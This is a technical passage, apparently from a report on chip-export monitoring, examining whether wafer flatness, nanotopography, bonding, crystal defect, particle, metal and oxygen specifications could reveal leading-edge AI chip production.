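
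The rule is also ambiguous for current chips. For a 7 nm process, it would require an SFQR of 7 nm if applied to the process name, but about 20 nm if applied to the half-pitch of the tightest wiring.

ITRS contributors justified their wafer targets more formally, aiming to set each one so that the property in question would reduce a chipmaker's leading-edge yield by no more than 1%. They acknowledged that meeting these targets could be very expensive, and offered chipmakers a worksheet for deciding whether it was worth paying a supplier to check the site flatness of every wafer, given the value of the dies that might otherwise fail. Two factories making similar chips could reasonably decide differently.

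A survey reported by Huff and colleagues in 2005 found that chipmakers' SFQR limits fell into two clusters. One group set the limit at roughly the size of the chip generation, as the roadmap did, while the other accepted limits about 40% looser. The presentation does not break the answers down by company or type of chip, so the looser group may have had better chucks, less demanding products or a different view of the costs.

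This split would have made it hard to work out a factory's chip generation from its orders. On the same 2005 timeline, the generation for 2005 was 80 nm and the one for 2008 was 57 nm. A strict buyer making 80 nm chips would have asked for an SFQR of about 80 nm, and so would a relaxed buyer making 57 nm chips, since 57 nm × 1.4 is also about 80 nm.

The survey is more than twenty years old, and buyers of wafers for 7 nm processes may agree more closely. It is still rare evidence of what chipmakers actually ordered.

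### What is public about current wafers

No chipmaker appears to have published its flatness limits for wafers used at 7 nm or below. The May 2026 edition of SEMI M49, a guide to flatness-measuring equipment, covers generations from 130 nm to 3 nm. But it gives no wafer values for generations below 16 nm, because the specifications "are customer specific", and leaves customers and suppliers to agree on them privately.

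According to SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Europe TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2024), an international task force discussed at length whether to give the 11 nm to 3 nm generations the same reference values as 16 nm, and decided to prepare two versions of the draft. The discussion suggests that flatness needs may not have changed much since 16 nm, but the evidence is weak because the values were for testing measuring machines, not for buying wafers.

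According to the guide, the certificate of compliance that a supplier provides with its wafers usually includes flatness and the other dimensions. If an agreement gave inspectors access to these certificates, they could read the limits without measuring the wafers.

Patents show how flat wafer makers can make their wafers. Roettger and colleagues state that ordinary double-side polishing produces an average ESFQR of about 30 nm with a 1 mm edge exclusion. Their method reduces this to 8 nm or less. After polishing, a machine moves a narrow jet of abrasive fluid across the wafer, slowing over the high spots to remove more silicon there. A short final polish then smooths the surface. The European version of the patent (Röttger, Mühe and colleagues, 2024) has the same 8 nm limit.

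A second patent, *Semiconductor wafer having epitaxial layer* (2022), addresses the uneven rim that forms on epitaxial wafers because the added layer grows at different speeds on differently oriented crystal surfaces. The inventors covered the edge and back with a thin oxide so that the layer would grow only on the flat front. Their example wafer had a worst-sector ESFQR of 8 nm, compared with 23 nm for a wafer made without the oxide.

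Commercial catalogues list much looser limits. Silicon Valley Microelectronics offers 300 mm wafers with an SFQR below 50, 110, 130 or 250 nm. *300 mm test and monitor silicon wafers*, a product page from the Finnish supplier Okmetic, lists test wafers at 150 nm and a "super flat" type at 100 nm, though it gives the unit as "mm", evidently meaning micrometres. An older Siltronic patent, *Epitaxially coated semiconductor wafer and process for producing it* (Wenski, Altmann and colleagues, 2005), claimed an epitaxial wafer with an SFQR of 130 nm or less at its worst site. The table lists these figures.

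| Wafer | Measure | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| Wenski and colleagues, epitaxial wafer | SFQR, worst site | 130 nm or less |
| Roadmap target for 2010 | SFQR | Under 45 nm |
| Roadmap target for 2015 | SFQR | Perhaps 25 nm |
| Okmetic, most test wafers | SFQR | 150 nm or less |
| Okmetic, "super flat" test wafers | SFQR | 100 nm or less |
| Silicon Valley Microelectronics, flattest sample | SFQR | Under 50 nm |
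| Hu and colleagues, polished wafers | ESFQR, 2 mm exclusion | About 30 to 70 nm |
| Roettger and colleagues, ordinary polishing | ESFQR average, 1 mm exclusion | About 30 nm |
| Roettger and colleagues, with fluid jet | ESFQR average, 1 mm exclusion | 8 nm or less |
| *Semiconductor wafer having epitaxial layer* | ESFQR, worst sector, 1 mm exclusion | 10 nm or less |

The SFQR and ESFQR rows are not directly comparable, and none of the values is a known production limit for leading-edge logic. A patent may describe a wafer that its holder never sells, and a catalogue may omit grades that the supplier makes for its largest customers. The wafers that Hu and colleagues measured come closest to ordinary production, but their paper does not say which chips the wafers were for. It also gives no unit for ESFQR, although only nanometres would make sense.

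The table suggests that ordinary manufacturing is already good enough for much of the industry. Double-side polishing brings even the edge region to about 30 nm, and the middle of the wafer is probably flatter because it is easier to polish. Double-side polishing is usual for all 300 mm wafers, so a factory making older chips may well receive wafers much flatter than it ordered. An inspector who measured an unused wafer would learn how flat the supplier had made it, which might be quite different from the flatness limit in the contract.

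Exceptionally flat wafers have also been possible since at least 2007, when Griesmann and colleagues reported 300 mm wafers whose thickness varied by only about 40 nm across the wafer. They measured each wafer with infrared light and polished down the thicker areas with a magnetically controlled fluid. Time and cost probably limit the use of such methods more than a lack of know-how does.

### DRAM, legacy logic and test wafers

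DRAM needs about the same flatness as leading-edge logic. ITRS gave a single set of general wafer targets for DRAM, processors and other high-performance logic, based on DRAM half-pitch. Memory makers using the same scanners also have the same depth of focus. Buyers may still set different limits for the two, but no public source shows a consistent gap. A tight SFQR limit in an order could equally well come from a company making phone memory.

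The difference from legacy logic is also smaller than the process names suggest. Factories print the finest layers of 28 nm chips with immersion scanners, often at the same NA of 1.35 that SMIC uses for 7 nm. At the same NA, the lens allows the same depth of focus, although a 28 nm process can tolerate more variation in line width. Older processes use only dry scanners, which at an NA of 0.93 have a depth of focus about 50% greater than immersion scanners. Many dry scanners have a lower NA, which increases the depth of focus further.

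Even 200 mm wafers sometimes have to be very flat. The ITRS noted that some chipmakers were using them for generations beyond 90 nm, and that these wafers needed double-side polishing to be flat enough. Such wafers are a special grade for their size, but they are unrelated to AI chips.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Defect Challenges Grow At The Wafer Edge* reports that edge shape also affects how well surfaces bond, so makers of stacked chips need consistent roll-off from wafer to wafer. A chipmaker might therefore tighten its ESFQR limit without changing its lithography.

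A supplier can make several grades on one production line. *Double-Sided Polishing of Semiconductor Wafers with Dynamic Control*, a European patent application, describes a polishing machine whose controller looks up the specification for each batch and adjusts the flatness settings to match. If suppliers work this way, knowing which plant made the wafers would not reveal their grade, so a monitor would have to see individual orders.

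A small order for very flat wafers could be for calibrating a scanner rather than making chips. Okmetic sells its "super flat" wafers for checking lithography, because an uneven wafer could be mistaken for a fault in the scanner. The flattest sample from Silicon Valley Microelectronics is flatter than Okmetic's 100 nm limit, and the roadmap's old target for production wafers was far tighter. Some factories, including those that make only legacy chips, may want flatter wafers than Okmetic's for the same purpose.

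## Nanotopography, polishing and wafer bonding

A wafer can meet its flatness limits and still have shallow ripples, called nanotopography, that are a few nanometres to a few hundred nanometres high and roughly 0.2 to 20 mm wide. These ripples cause the most problems when a chipmaker polishes films on the wafer or bonds two wafers together. Bonding also changes the number and type of wafers a factory buys, so it may matter more to a monitor than the ripples do.

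### Ripples that a flatness test can miss

Roughness consists of features narrower than 0.2 mm, while bow and warp describe the shape of the whole wafer. Flatness is harder to separate from nanotopography because a lithography site is only millimetres wide. The main difference is that flatness values such as SFQR assume a chuck holds the back of the wafer perfectly flat, whereas nanotopography describes the front of an unclamped wafer.

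*Nanoparticle Engineering for Chemical-Mechanical Planarization* (Paik and Park, 2009) describes a wafer whose front and back ripple in parallel. Its thickness is the same everywhere, so a chuck that flattens the back also flattens the front, and the wafer counts as perfectly flat. The ripples return when the chuck releases the wafer. Polishing machines in chip factories press on the wafer through a soft film or an airbag, which absorbs the bumps on the back and leaves the front wavy.

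Some measuring machines scan a laser across the surface, record the angle of the reflection, and add up the slopes to get heights. The others are interferometers, which combine light reflected from the wafer with light from a reference mirror and calculate height from the resulting pattern. The raw map mostly shows the wafer's overall bending, which is about 10 µm even on a good wafer, so software has to filter out the long wavelengths before the ripples become visible.

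The choice of filter affects the measured height of nanotopography. Turner, Spearing and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of Nanotopography in Direct Wafer Bonding*, used the type of filter specified in SEMI M43, the standard for reporting nanotopography. Because their images were small, they set it to remove waves longer than about 10 mm instead of the more common 20 mm. They thought this setting was the likely reason their heights were at the low end of the published range.

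A second standard, SEMI M78 (*Guide for Determining Nanotopography of Unpatterned Silicon Wafers High Volume Manufacturing*), covers wafers that suppliers sell to chipmakers. It specifies a peak-to-valley measure, the difference between the highest and lowest points within a given area. Software moves a window, often 2 mm or 10 mm across, over the whole map and records this difference at each position. If a ripple repeats every 10 mm and is 20 nm high from trough to crest, a 10 mm window captures the full 20 nm, but a 2 mm window captures at most about 12 nm. A limit of 15 nm would therefore reject this wafer with the larger window and accept it with the smaller one.

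### How wafer makers create and remove ripples

The ripples begin at the saw, whose wires wander slightly and leave both faces of the slice wavy. Lapping removes much of the waviness because its rigid plates wear down the crests first. Grinding is less reliable because the grinder usually holds the slice on a vacuum chuck, which pulls it flat. The wheel cuts a level surface, but the waves return when the chuck releases the slice.

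Single-side polishing can fail in the same way. In the older method that Paik and Park describe, the wafer maker fixes the back of the wafer to a flat ceramic plate with wax. If etching has left the back uneven, the wafer is under stress while the machine polishes its front. The front looks smooth on the plate, but the back's unevenness shows through once the wafer comes off.

Park's group tested this on wafers prepared with three kinds of etching, each followed by one of two kinds of single-side polishing. Wafers etched in acid and polished on wax had the largest ripples. The smoothest wafers were etched with a combination of acid and alkali, then polished by a method in which the shape of the back had little effect.

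Double-side polishing avoids most of the problem because the wafer floats between two pads and nothing forces it out of its natural shape. In the early 2000s, ripples were typically around 100 nm high on single-side polished wafers and around 30 nm high on double-side polished ones. The final polish still matters. Turner and colleagues measured three 150 mm wafers and found that the one with a rough double-side polish would be the hardest to bond. The one with a fine double-side polish would be the easiest, and the one with a fine single-side polish would be only slightly harder.

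Makers of legacy chips on 300 mm wafers also get most of this benefit, as they do with flatness. The ITRS gave both nanotopography and flatness as reasons to polish some 200 mm wafers on both sides.

### How polishing thins a film over the high spots

Chipmakers level the films on a wafer by chemical-mechanical planarization, or CMP. A machine presses the wafer face down against a moving pad wetted with slurry, a liquid containing fine abrasive particles. One of the first uses of CMP on a new wafer is to make shallow trench isolation, the insulation between neighbouring transistors. The chipmaker covers the silicon with a protective layer of nitride, etches trenches through the nitride into the silicon, and fills them with silicon oxide. CMP then removes the excess oxide down to the nitride.

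Ripples in the wafer make this step less uniform. The oxide has nearly the same thickness everywhere when it is deposited, so its surface follows the ripples below. A stiff pad spans the hollows and presses hardest on the crests, where it removes oxide faster. As the surface becomes level, the film gets thinner over the crests than over the hollows. Stopping too early leaves oxide on the nitride in the hollows, but polishing until the hollows are clear may remove too much material over the crests.

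Paik and Park describe the geometry with a simple sum:

h(x) = w(x) + f(x)

Here w is the height of the silicon at point x, f is the thickness of the film, and h is the height of the film's surface. If the pad makes the surface perfectly level, h is constant and f(x) equals a constant minus w(x). The film is then 20 nm thinner over a crest 20 nm high.

Real pads bend, so they follow some ripples and flatten others. The longest distance over which a pad can level a step is called its planarization length. A ripple much longer than this does little harm because the pad follows it. For shorter ripples, Paik and Park use a transfer function T, which depends on the wavelength λ:

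|F(λ)|² = T(λ) × |W(λ)|²

W and F are the sizes of the ripples in the silicon and in the film thickness. If T were 0.25 at a wavelength of 5 mm, a 20 nm ripple in the silicon would produce a 10 nm variation in the film. A softer pad would reduce T but would be worse at levelling the chip's circuit pattern, which is the purpose of polishing.

Park's group polished unpatterned oxide films on their six types of wafer. The variation in film thickness was unrelated to the ripples before polishing but closely correlated with them afterwards. Each 10 nm increase in the standard deviation of the ripples was associated with about 1.4 nm more variation in oxide thickness.

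They found a larger effect with polysilicon, which flash memory makers used for the part of the cell that stores charge. Along 10 mm scans, the remaining film was thinnest over the crests. They then modelled memory cells whose polysilicon was meant to be 45 nm high. Within 10 mm, roughly the width of the chip, the height ranged from 30.1 nm over a crest to 59.9 nm over a trough. Cells that differ this much respond differently to the same programming voltage. Flash makers have since moved to vertical stacks of cells, so the numbers are dated, but the thinning would affect any film that a stiff pad levels.

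The damage also depends on the slurry. Cho, Jeon and Park (2006), in *Dependence of Nanotopography Impact on Fumed Silica and Ceria Slurry*, found that ripples affected oxide thickness 2.8 times as much with a ceria slurry as with a silica one. Paik and Park report experiments in which adding a surfactant, a chemical that coats the film, made the thickness variation worse when the abrasive particles were small but had little effect when they were large. Their explanation is that small particles cannot get through the coating in the hollows, so they wear away only the crests. The slurry that levels the surface best therefore leaves a film with the most uneven thickness.

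Two factories making the same chip could thus need different nanotopography limits. This may help explain why chipmakers were either very interested in nanotopography or not interested at all, as Huff and colleagues reported in 2005, although they gave no reason for the split in their slides.

A tight nanotopography limit would be poor evidence of AI chip production, because many legacy chips also go through the polishing step in shallow trench isolation. Chipmakers adopted that technique when features shrank below about 500 nm. No chipmaker appears to have published its nanotopography or flatness limits for 7 nm or below.

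### Why bonding needs smooth wafers

Direct bonding joins two wafers without glue. If the surfaces are clean and smooth enough, they stick on contact at room temperature, and heating then strengthens the bond. Ripples in the surfaces leave gaps that the wafers must bend to close. Turner and colleagues treat this as an energy balance, in which the bond spreads only if sticking releases more energy than bending the wafers requires.

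In a calculation for a weak bond between standard 150 mm wafers, ripples start to matter above about 5 nm in height at a wavelength of 1 mm, or 90 nm at 10 mm. Ripples with shorter wavelengths are harder to close because the silicon must bend more sharply. The bending energy rises with the square of the height, so a bond that releases a hundred times as much energy can close ripples ten times as high.

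For ripples longer than about 3 mm, the energy also rises with the cube of the wafer's thickness. A standard 300 mm wafer is 775 µm thick and a 150 mm wafer is 675 µm thick, so the 90 nm threshold would fall to about 73 nm for the larger wafer. These thresholds are for bare silicon. Before a factory bonds wafers that already carry circuits, it polishes the films on top, which can make the contact surface flatter than the silicon underneath.

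Direct bonding was long used mainly for sensors, tiny mechanical devices and wafers with a buried insulating layer. It has since spread to mainstream logic and memory, and some newer uses require an extra wafer for each finished wafer.

Backside power delivery is the main example of wafer bonding in logic. Most chips carry both power and signals through wiring above the transistors. To move the power lines underneath, the chipmaker first builds the transistors and signal wiring as usual, then bonds that side to a blank carrier wafer. It turns the pair over, removes nearly all of the original silicon, and builds the power lines on the exposed back. The remaining silicon is too thin to support itself, so the carrier stays in the finished chip, and each finished wafer uses up two starting wafers.

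Intel uses backside power delivery in its 18A process, and TSMC chose A16 as its first process to include it. Accelerators do not need it. NVIDIA's Rubin, for example, uses TSMC's 3 nm generation, which supplies power from the front.

Bonded NAND also takes two wafers, but the second holds working circuits, unlike the carrier in backside power delivery. The manufacturer builds the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on the other, then joins them face to face. The Chinese company YMTC and the Japanese company Kioxia both make flash memory this way. Each wafer can go through the process that suits it, and the control circuits can use a fairly old logic process.

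Most manufacturers have joined the DRAM dies in HBM with tiny solder bumps instead of direct bonds. They attach each DRAM wafer to a temporary carrier while they thin it, then remove the carrier, which they can often reuse. A twelve-die stack needs twelve DRAM dies with either method, so stacking alone adds no extra wafers. Memory makers have been developing direct bonding for taller stacks. This method would require smoother surfaces but not necessarily more wafers.

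| Product | What the manufacturer joins | Extra wafer per finished wafer? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic with backside power | Circuit wafer and blank carrier | Yes, a blank wafer that stays in the chip |
| Bonded NAND | Memory-cell wafer and control-circuit wafer | Yes, a wafer with working circuits |
| HBM with solder bumps | Thinned DRAM dies | No, apart from wear on reusable carriers |
| Stacked image sensors | Light-sensing wafer and logic wafer | Yes, a wafer with working circuits |

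The image sensors in the last row go mainly into phone cameras. Their makers were bonding wafers in large volumes well before backside power delivery reached production, so an order for wafers smooth enough to bond has many innocent explanations.

### Polished wafers are not only for memory

A monitor may not be able to tell logic production from memory production by whether the wafers are epitaxial or polished. SEMI linked AI demand in 2025 to epitaxial wafers for logic and polished wafers for HBM. However, Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026), a news report on SEMI's results for the third quarter of 2026, states that bonding and advanced packaging continued to support demand for 300 mm polished wafers.

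The statement gives no breakdown, so the size of this demand is unknown. Some of it probably comes from carriers, which don't need an epitaxial layer because they have no transistors. Some may come from interposers, thin pieces of silicon that carry the wiring between the dies in a package. Many AI accelerators use interposers or smaller silicon bridges to connect logic to HBM, so a packaging plant could buy polished wafers for accelerators without making any memory.

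Counting epitaxial wafers as logic and polished wafers as memory can overstate memory production. A company that orders 10,000 of each a month would appear to make 10,000 wafers of logic and 10,000 of memory, but if its process uses backside power delivery, it may be making 10,000 wafers of logic and no memory. The same problem arises at a factory making bonded NAND, where 20,000 polished wafers yield only 10,000 finished ones.

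Matching orders for epitaxial and polished wafers could in principle point to backside power delivery, and therefore to very advanced logic. But chips with backside power aren't necessarily AI chips, since Intel's first 18A products included laptop processors. A company that makes both ordinary logic and DRAM could also place the same orders. A producer could hide its carrier wafer purchases by buying through a different company, or perhaps avoid them by re-polishing used test wafers.

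## Crystal defects, surface particles and oxygen content

A very flat wafer can still produce bad chips if its surface has pits or particles, or if the silicon contains the wrong amount of oxygen. Limits on these properties might interest a monitor because an accelerator's logic dies are unusually large, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Wafer makers determine much of a wafer's quality in these respects when they grow the crystal in a furnace.

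### How pulling speed determines the defects

The atoms in a silicon crystal sit in a regular lattice, but hot silicon always contains some defects. A vacancy is a lattice site with no atom, and a self-interstitial is an extra silicon atom squeezed between sites. Both enter the crystal as it solidifies. When they meet, the extra atom fills the empty site and both defects disappear.

Válek and Šik's *Defect Engineering During Czochralski Crystal Growth and Silicon Wafer Manufacturing* uses a theory that Voronkov published in 1982 to explain whether vacancies or interstitials are left over. Vacancies start out slightly more numerous, and the rising crystal carries them up from the melt, so faster pulling brings in more of them. Interstitials diffuse faster than vacancies, and more of them spread up into the crystal when the temperature falls steeply above the melt. The outcome therefore depends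 on the pulling speed v divided by the temperature gradient G.

Vacancies and interstitials do most of their cancelling within 2 or 3 cm of the melt, at around 1300°C. If v/G is above a critical value, the vacancies left over gather into voids as the crystal cools. Interstitials are left over when v/G is below that value, and they form dislocation loops, which are rings around which the atomic planes no longer line up. Close to the critical value, too few of either remain to form large defects.

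The critical ratio of pull speed to temperature gradient is about 0.13 mm² per kelvin per minute. *Relating Microdefects to Growth Conditions in Czochralski Si Crystal Growth* (Voigt and Weichmann, 2003) gives 1.34, which is probably a slip by a factor of ten. At 1.34, growers would have to pull crystals several times faster than they do to get any voids, yet voids are common. With the lower value and a gradient of 4 K/mm, the critical speed is about 0.54 mm per minute. A crystal pulled at 0.8 mm per minute would contain voids, and one pulled at 0.4 mm per minute would contain loops.

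Hitting the critical value across a whole crystal is difficult because the edge cools faster than the centre. If G is 4 K/mm in the centre and 5 K/mm at the edge, the critical speed is 0.54 mm per minute in the centre and 0.67 at the edge. A crystal pulled at 0.6 mm per minute would then have voids in the centre and loops around the edge. To avoid both, the wafer maker has to even out the gradient and then keep the speed within a narrow band.

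The pulling speed must also stay steady. Voigt and Weichmann simulated a 200 mm crystal whose speed fell and then rose, and compared it with a real crystal grown in the same way. Both had a band rich in interstitials in the middle, with vacancies above and below. In the simulation, interstitials from this band spread into the neighbouring silicon before it cooled, so v/G at freezing did not correctly predict the defects.

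Growers who want the cheapest crystal usually pull fast and accept voids. At the two speeds in the example above, 0.8 and 0.54 mm per minute, a metre of crystal takes about 21 and 31 hours to grow. "Defect-free" crystal therefore takes more furnace time, and more of it may fail inspection. The term means that the crystal has no voids or loops large enough to matter, but it still contains oxygen, dopant atoms and isolated vacancies or interstitials.

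### Pits, annealed wafers and who needs them

A typical void is about 100 nm across and has a thin oxide lining. Where the polished surface cuts through a void, it leaves a pit called a crystal-originated particle (COP). Engineers called the pits particles because they mistook them for particles when inspection machines first detected them. Válek and Šik put the usual density of voids at about a million per cubic centimetre. At that density, a flat surface would cut through roughly ten voids per square centimetre, or about 7,000 on a 300 mm wafer.

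COPs can weaken the thin insulating layer under a transistor's gate, which may then leak or break down. They have caused failures in DRAM, and voids just below the surface can cause leakage in power devices. Pulling the crystal too slowly replaces COPs with dislocation loops, which are a worse problem. The loops are larger, from about one micrometre to tens of micrometres, and can short-circuit a device if metal atoms collect along them.

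It is less clear how much COPs matter as chips shrink. Huff reported in 2000 that their effect on gate insulation became negligible once the oxide was about 5 nm thick, and that earlier heating steps usually healed pits near the surface. He questioned whether highly perfect crystal was worth its price. However, he was writing about flat transistors. At 7 nm, transistors use upright silicon fins roughly 30 nm apart, so a 100 nm pit that survived until the factory etched the fins would damage several of them.

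COPs also interfere with inspection. The 2011 edition of ITRS gave this as the reason chipmakers increasingly wanted polished wafers without them. A factory looks for new particles after each important step, and thousands of harmless pits make a few harmful particles hard to find.

A wafer maker that has grown ordinary crystal can still remove the pits by annealing, or heating the finished wafers in hydrogen or argon. The oxide lining of voids near the surface dissolves, and silicon atoms move in to fill the holes. In an example from Válek and Šik, two hours at 1180°C in hydrogen removed most of the COPs that a scanner could detect. Voids deeper in the wafer remain, but they lie below the transistors. The maker can also grow a new layer of silicon over the voids, as the next section describes.

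Annealing takes furnace time and can dissolve the tiny oxygen clusters that would later trap metals. The Japanese wafer maker Shin-Etsu Handotai (SEH) adds nitrogen to the crystal, which helps the clusters survive and also makes the voids smaller and therefore easier to remove. SEH sells these wafers for flash memory, DRAM and logic.

None of these specifications is unique to AI chips. SEH describes ordinary crystal as generally suitable for processes above 180 nm and recommends considering better material at 180 nm and below. By that guide, many legacy chips need low-defect wafers. Factories also buy COP-free wafers just to count the particles their machines add.

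A monitor could easily miss these differences in customs forms or shipping records. ITRS counted both annealed wafers and defect-free crystal as kinds of polished wafer, so the label "polished" alone would not distinguish them from the cheapest grade.

### How scanners count what is on the surface

To count particles and pits, a machine sweeps a laser spot over the wafer, usually while the wafer spins. Clean, smooth silicon reflects the beam in one direction, but a particle or pit scatters some of the light to the side, where detectors record a flash and its position. The machine compares the brightness of each flash with that of flashes from latex spheres of known diameter, and reports the size of the particle or pit as the diameter of a sphere that would produce an equally bright flash.

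The size a scanner reports can be quite different from the physical size. According to SEH, COPs that are 100 to 150 nm across typically register at 80 to 120 nm. Some scanners compare the light scattered in different directions to tell pits from particles, but the separation is imperfect.

Very small particles are hard to detect because the light they scatter falls with roughly the sixth power of their diameter. A 30 nm particle scatters only about one sixty-fourth as much light as a 60 nm one. Below some size, a particle's signal can't be distinguished from the light scattered by the roughness of the silicon surface. Operators therefore set a detection threshold, and a defect count means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

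Published COP counts depend heavily on the measurement method. SEH reports 200 to 1,000 per ordinary 200 mm wafer, or about 0.6 to 3 per square centimetre. Válek and Šik report 10 to 100 per square centimetre, but they count after repeated washing in a solution that etches the pits and makes them easier to see. The wafers may also differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the washing and the detection thresholds.

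Engineers often convert between thresholds by assuming that the number of particles above a given size falls with the square of that size:

D₂ = D₁ × (d₁ / d₂)²

Here D₁ is the density of particles larger than d₁, and D₂ the density of those larger than d₂. A wafer with 10 particles above 65 nm should have about 40 above 32.5 nm and about 106 above 20 nm. In 2011, ITRS stated that particles below 28 nm could not be measured on wafers and that many factories worked out their limits from counts at 65 nm. Scanners have improved since then, but the particle size of concern keeps shrinking. A more recent conference notice, SEMI's *SPCC Speaker Bio Gary Van Schooneveld*, describes the critical particle size in roadmaps for ultrapure water as heading towards 1 nm, too small for optical counters.

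The square law is itself only a rule of thumb. Huff and colleagues listed it in 2005 among the assumptions that needed checking.

### From defect density to yield

The industry roadmap used a simple formula to turn defects into lost chips:

Y = exp(−D·R·A)

Y is the share of dies that survive, D the number of defects per square centimetre, R the fraction of defects that are fatal to the die they land on, and A the area of the die. D·R·A is the average number of fatal defects per die. If defects fall at random, the exponential gives the chance that a die has no fatal defects.

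At a density of 0.01 defects per square centimetre, a 300 mm wafer has about seven defects. If one in five is fatal, the expected number of fatal defects per die (D·R·A) is 0.016 for an 8 cm² accelerator die and 0.002 for a 1 cm² phone-sized die, giving yields of about 98.4% and 99.8%. The share of dies lost is about eight times as high for the larger die, but a wafer holds far fewer of them, so the loss is only around one die per wafer in both cases.

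ITRS started from its limit of 1% yield loss and used this calculation to find how many defects a wafer could have. With R at 0.2, the limit was about 4 defects per wafer for the 8 cm² die and about 36 for the 1 cm² die. The roadmap's 2007 edition allowed at most 0.003 large defects per square centimetre in epitaxial wafers for processors and 0.011 for DRAM. The same calculation gave different limits only because the edition assumed a 3.1 cm² processor and a 0.93 cm² DRAM chip.

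A factory making very large dies thus has a reason to pay for cleaner wafers, but the formula is much too rough to work out a die size from a purchase order, because the value of R is largely a guess. ITRS used 0.2 for particles, which it called "not universally valid", and 0.5 or 1 for different defects in epitaxial wafers. If every defect in the example were fatal, the yield of the 8 cm² die would fall to 92.3%.

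The area to use in the formula is also uncertain. A particle that lands between circuits may do no harm, so for particles the roadmap used an "effective" area smaller than the die. If only a tenth of the accelerator die were vulnerable, its yield would be 99.8%, the same as the small die's yield when its full area is counted. Real defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more dies free of defects than the formula predicts. In 2011, ITRS described validation of such models as elusive after more than forty years of chipmaking.

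Other products can need equally few defects. A full-frame camera sensor measures 36 by 24 mm, or 8.6 cm², slightly more than the accelerator die in the example. Car and medical chips are usually much smaller, but a failure can be dangerous. The 2007 edition of ITRS noted that such applications require a yield of 99.99999%, whereas the roadmap's particle model assumed 99%, and that the resulting limits on defect density would be far below the roadmap's own. A low particle count alone could therefore indicate chips for brake controllers as easily as AI accelerators. The particles that matter are larger on the older processes used for these products, so a monitor would need to see both the count and the size threshold.

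### The dispute over small particles

In 2005, the roadmap's contributors disagreed about how small a particle had to be to be acceptable on a new wafer. One proposal set the limit at half the technology generation, or 32.5 nm for 65 nm chips. Some users called this "folly" in comments that Huff and colleagues presented. These users argued that a wafer goes through many steps before the factory forms the transistor gates, and that the processing and inspection machines add particles of their own, so a few more on the incoming wafer might make little difference. They also cited customer specifications that allowed particles as large as the full generation, or larger.

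The group responsible for cleaning disagreed, saying chipmakers did need the half-generation limit. It also worried that looser limits for new wafers would mislead makers of cleaning equipment about how clean a wafer must be before the gate step.

The ITRS roadmap never fully settled which particle size to use, and one chapter of its 2007 edition used two. It allowed new 300 mm wafers 218 particles of 65 nm or larger, but limited wafers just before the gate step to about 75 particles at 32.5 nm. By the square law, under which particle counts fall with the square of size, the second limit corresponds to about 19 particles at 65 nm, so it was more than ten times as strict. Part of the gap was deliberate, because the contributors assumed that cleaning would remove at least half of the contamination. The groups that set the two limits also estimated the vulnerable area differently.

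For 2005 chips, the users probably had the better case, because they could point to specifications that worked. It is harder to say who would be right at 7 nm. By 2011, ITRS was warning that some newer ways of depositing films magnify defects, so a particle too small to matter by itself could grow into one that does. That favours stricter limits, but a 7 nm wafer also goes through even more steps that can add particles. Chipmakers' current particle limits are unknown.

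### Metal contamination

Even tiny amounts of metals such as iron, copper and nickel cause leakage when they reach the transistors. The 2007 ITRS set a target of 5 × 10⁹ atoms per square centimetre for the metals most harmful to gate insulation. A silicon surface has about 6.8 × 10¹⁴ atoms per square centimetre, so the target is about seven metal atoms per million surface silicon atoms.

The target applies just before the factory forms the gate. Wafers can arrive dirtier than that because the factory cleans them first. Huff reported that cleaning removed more than 95% of critical metals such as iron, so a wafer that arrived with 10¹¹ atoms per square centimetre could end up below 10¹⁰. In 2000, most suppliers could already deliver wafers just below 10¹⁰, but he doubted that the extra purity was worth paying for.

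Metal limits are unlikely to distinguish wafers for leading-edge logic from wafers for other chips. ITRS kept its metal target constant from the 65 nm generation of 2007 to the 11 nm generation it expected in 2022, partly because it had no data on how metals would affect new gate materials. Image sensors are also very sensitive to metals, because metal atoms release stray charge that shows up as a signal in the dark. SEH sells epitaxial wafers with especially low metal content for image sensors.

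### What oxygen does inside the wafer

Oxygen enters the crystal from the crucible, whose silica wall slowly dissolves in the molten silicon. Most of it evaporates from the surface of the melt, and only about 1% ends up in the crystal. The wafer maker can adjust the amount by changing how fast the crucible rotates and how gas flows over the melt. To get very low oxygen levels, it applies a magnetic field, which slows the currents in the melt that carry oxygen to the crystal.

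A moderate amount of oxygen makes the wafer stronger. When a furnace heats a wafer unevenly, dislocations can slide through the crystal and leave permanent steps, a fault called slip. Oxygen atoms and small oxygen clusters hold the dislocations in place. This is one reason Czochralski wafers became more popular than the purer float-zone kind. Too much clustering, however, weakens the wafer.

At most processing temperatures, the crystal contains more oxygen than it can dissolve. The excess gradually forms small particles of silicon oxide, called precipitates. Their number and size depend heavily on how the wafer is heated. Válek and Šik heated a wafer containing 9.7 × 10¹⁷ oxygen atoms per cubic centimetre. After 10 hours at 750°C, only about 1% of the oxygen had precipitated, but this was enough to form seeds. A further 20 hours at 1050°C raised this to 91%.

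Precipitates deep in the wafer are useful because they trap metals, an effect called gettering. Metal atoms move easily through hot silicon, but the silicon can hold fewer of them as it cools. The metal atoms then settle at the precipitates and in the damaged crystal around them, away from the transistors. Precipitates among the transistors would cause leakage, so the top layer must stay free of them. In the traditional method, the factory first heats the wafer above 1100°C to drive oxygen out of the top few tens of micrometres. It then forms precipitate seeds at about 700°C and grows them at about 1000°C.

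Oxygen can also change how the wafer conducts. Near 450°C, oxygen atoms form small chains called thermal donors, which release electrons as a dopant does. Temperatures above 600°C break them up, but factories often heat wafers to 350 to 500°C late in production, while making the wiring. In ordinary wafers, the dopant usually outnumbers the donors. But a wafer for radio chips may have a resistivity above 1,000 ohm-cm, which means only about 10¹³ dopant atoms per cubic centimetre, and a similar number of donors could ruin it.

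### Why an oxygen value needs its scale

Laboratories have used several factors to convert infrared absorption into oxygen content. The standards body ASTM originally multiplied the absorption by 4.81 × 10¹⁷, then changed the factor to 2.45 × 10¹⁷ in the early 1980s. The later international value is 3.14 × 10¹⁷.

A wafer with an absorption of 2.5 per centimetre has an oxygen content of 24 parts per million atoms (ppma) on the oldest ASTM scale, 12 on its successor and 16 on the international one.

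Scale names can be confusing too. Engineers often use "new ASTM" for the early-1980s factor, but Válek and Šik use it for a later ASTM standard that adopted the international value. SEH lists 8 ppma on its own scale alongside 6.4 ppma on ASTM's.

Some published values in the table are converted to the early-1980s ASTM scale. Huff and Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, do not state their scales, so their values are assumed to be on the oldest one. On that assumption, their ranges agree well with those of Válek and Šik.

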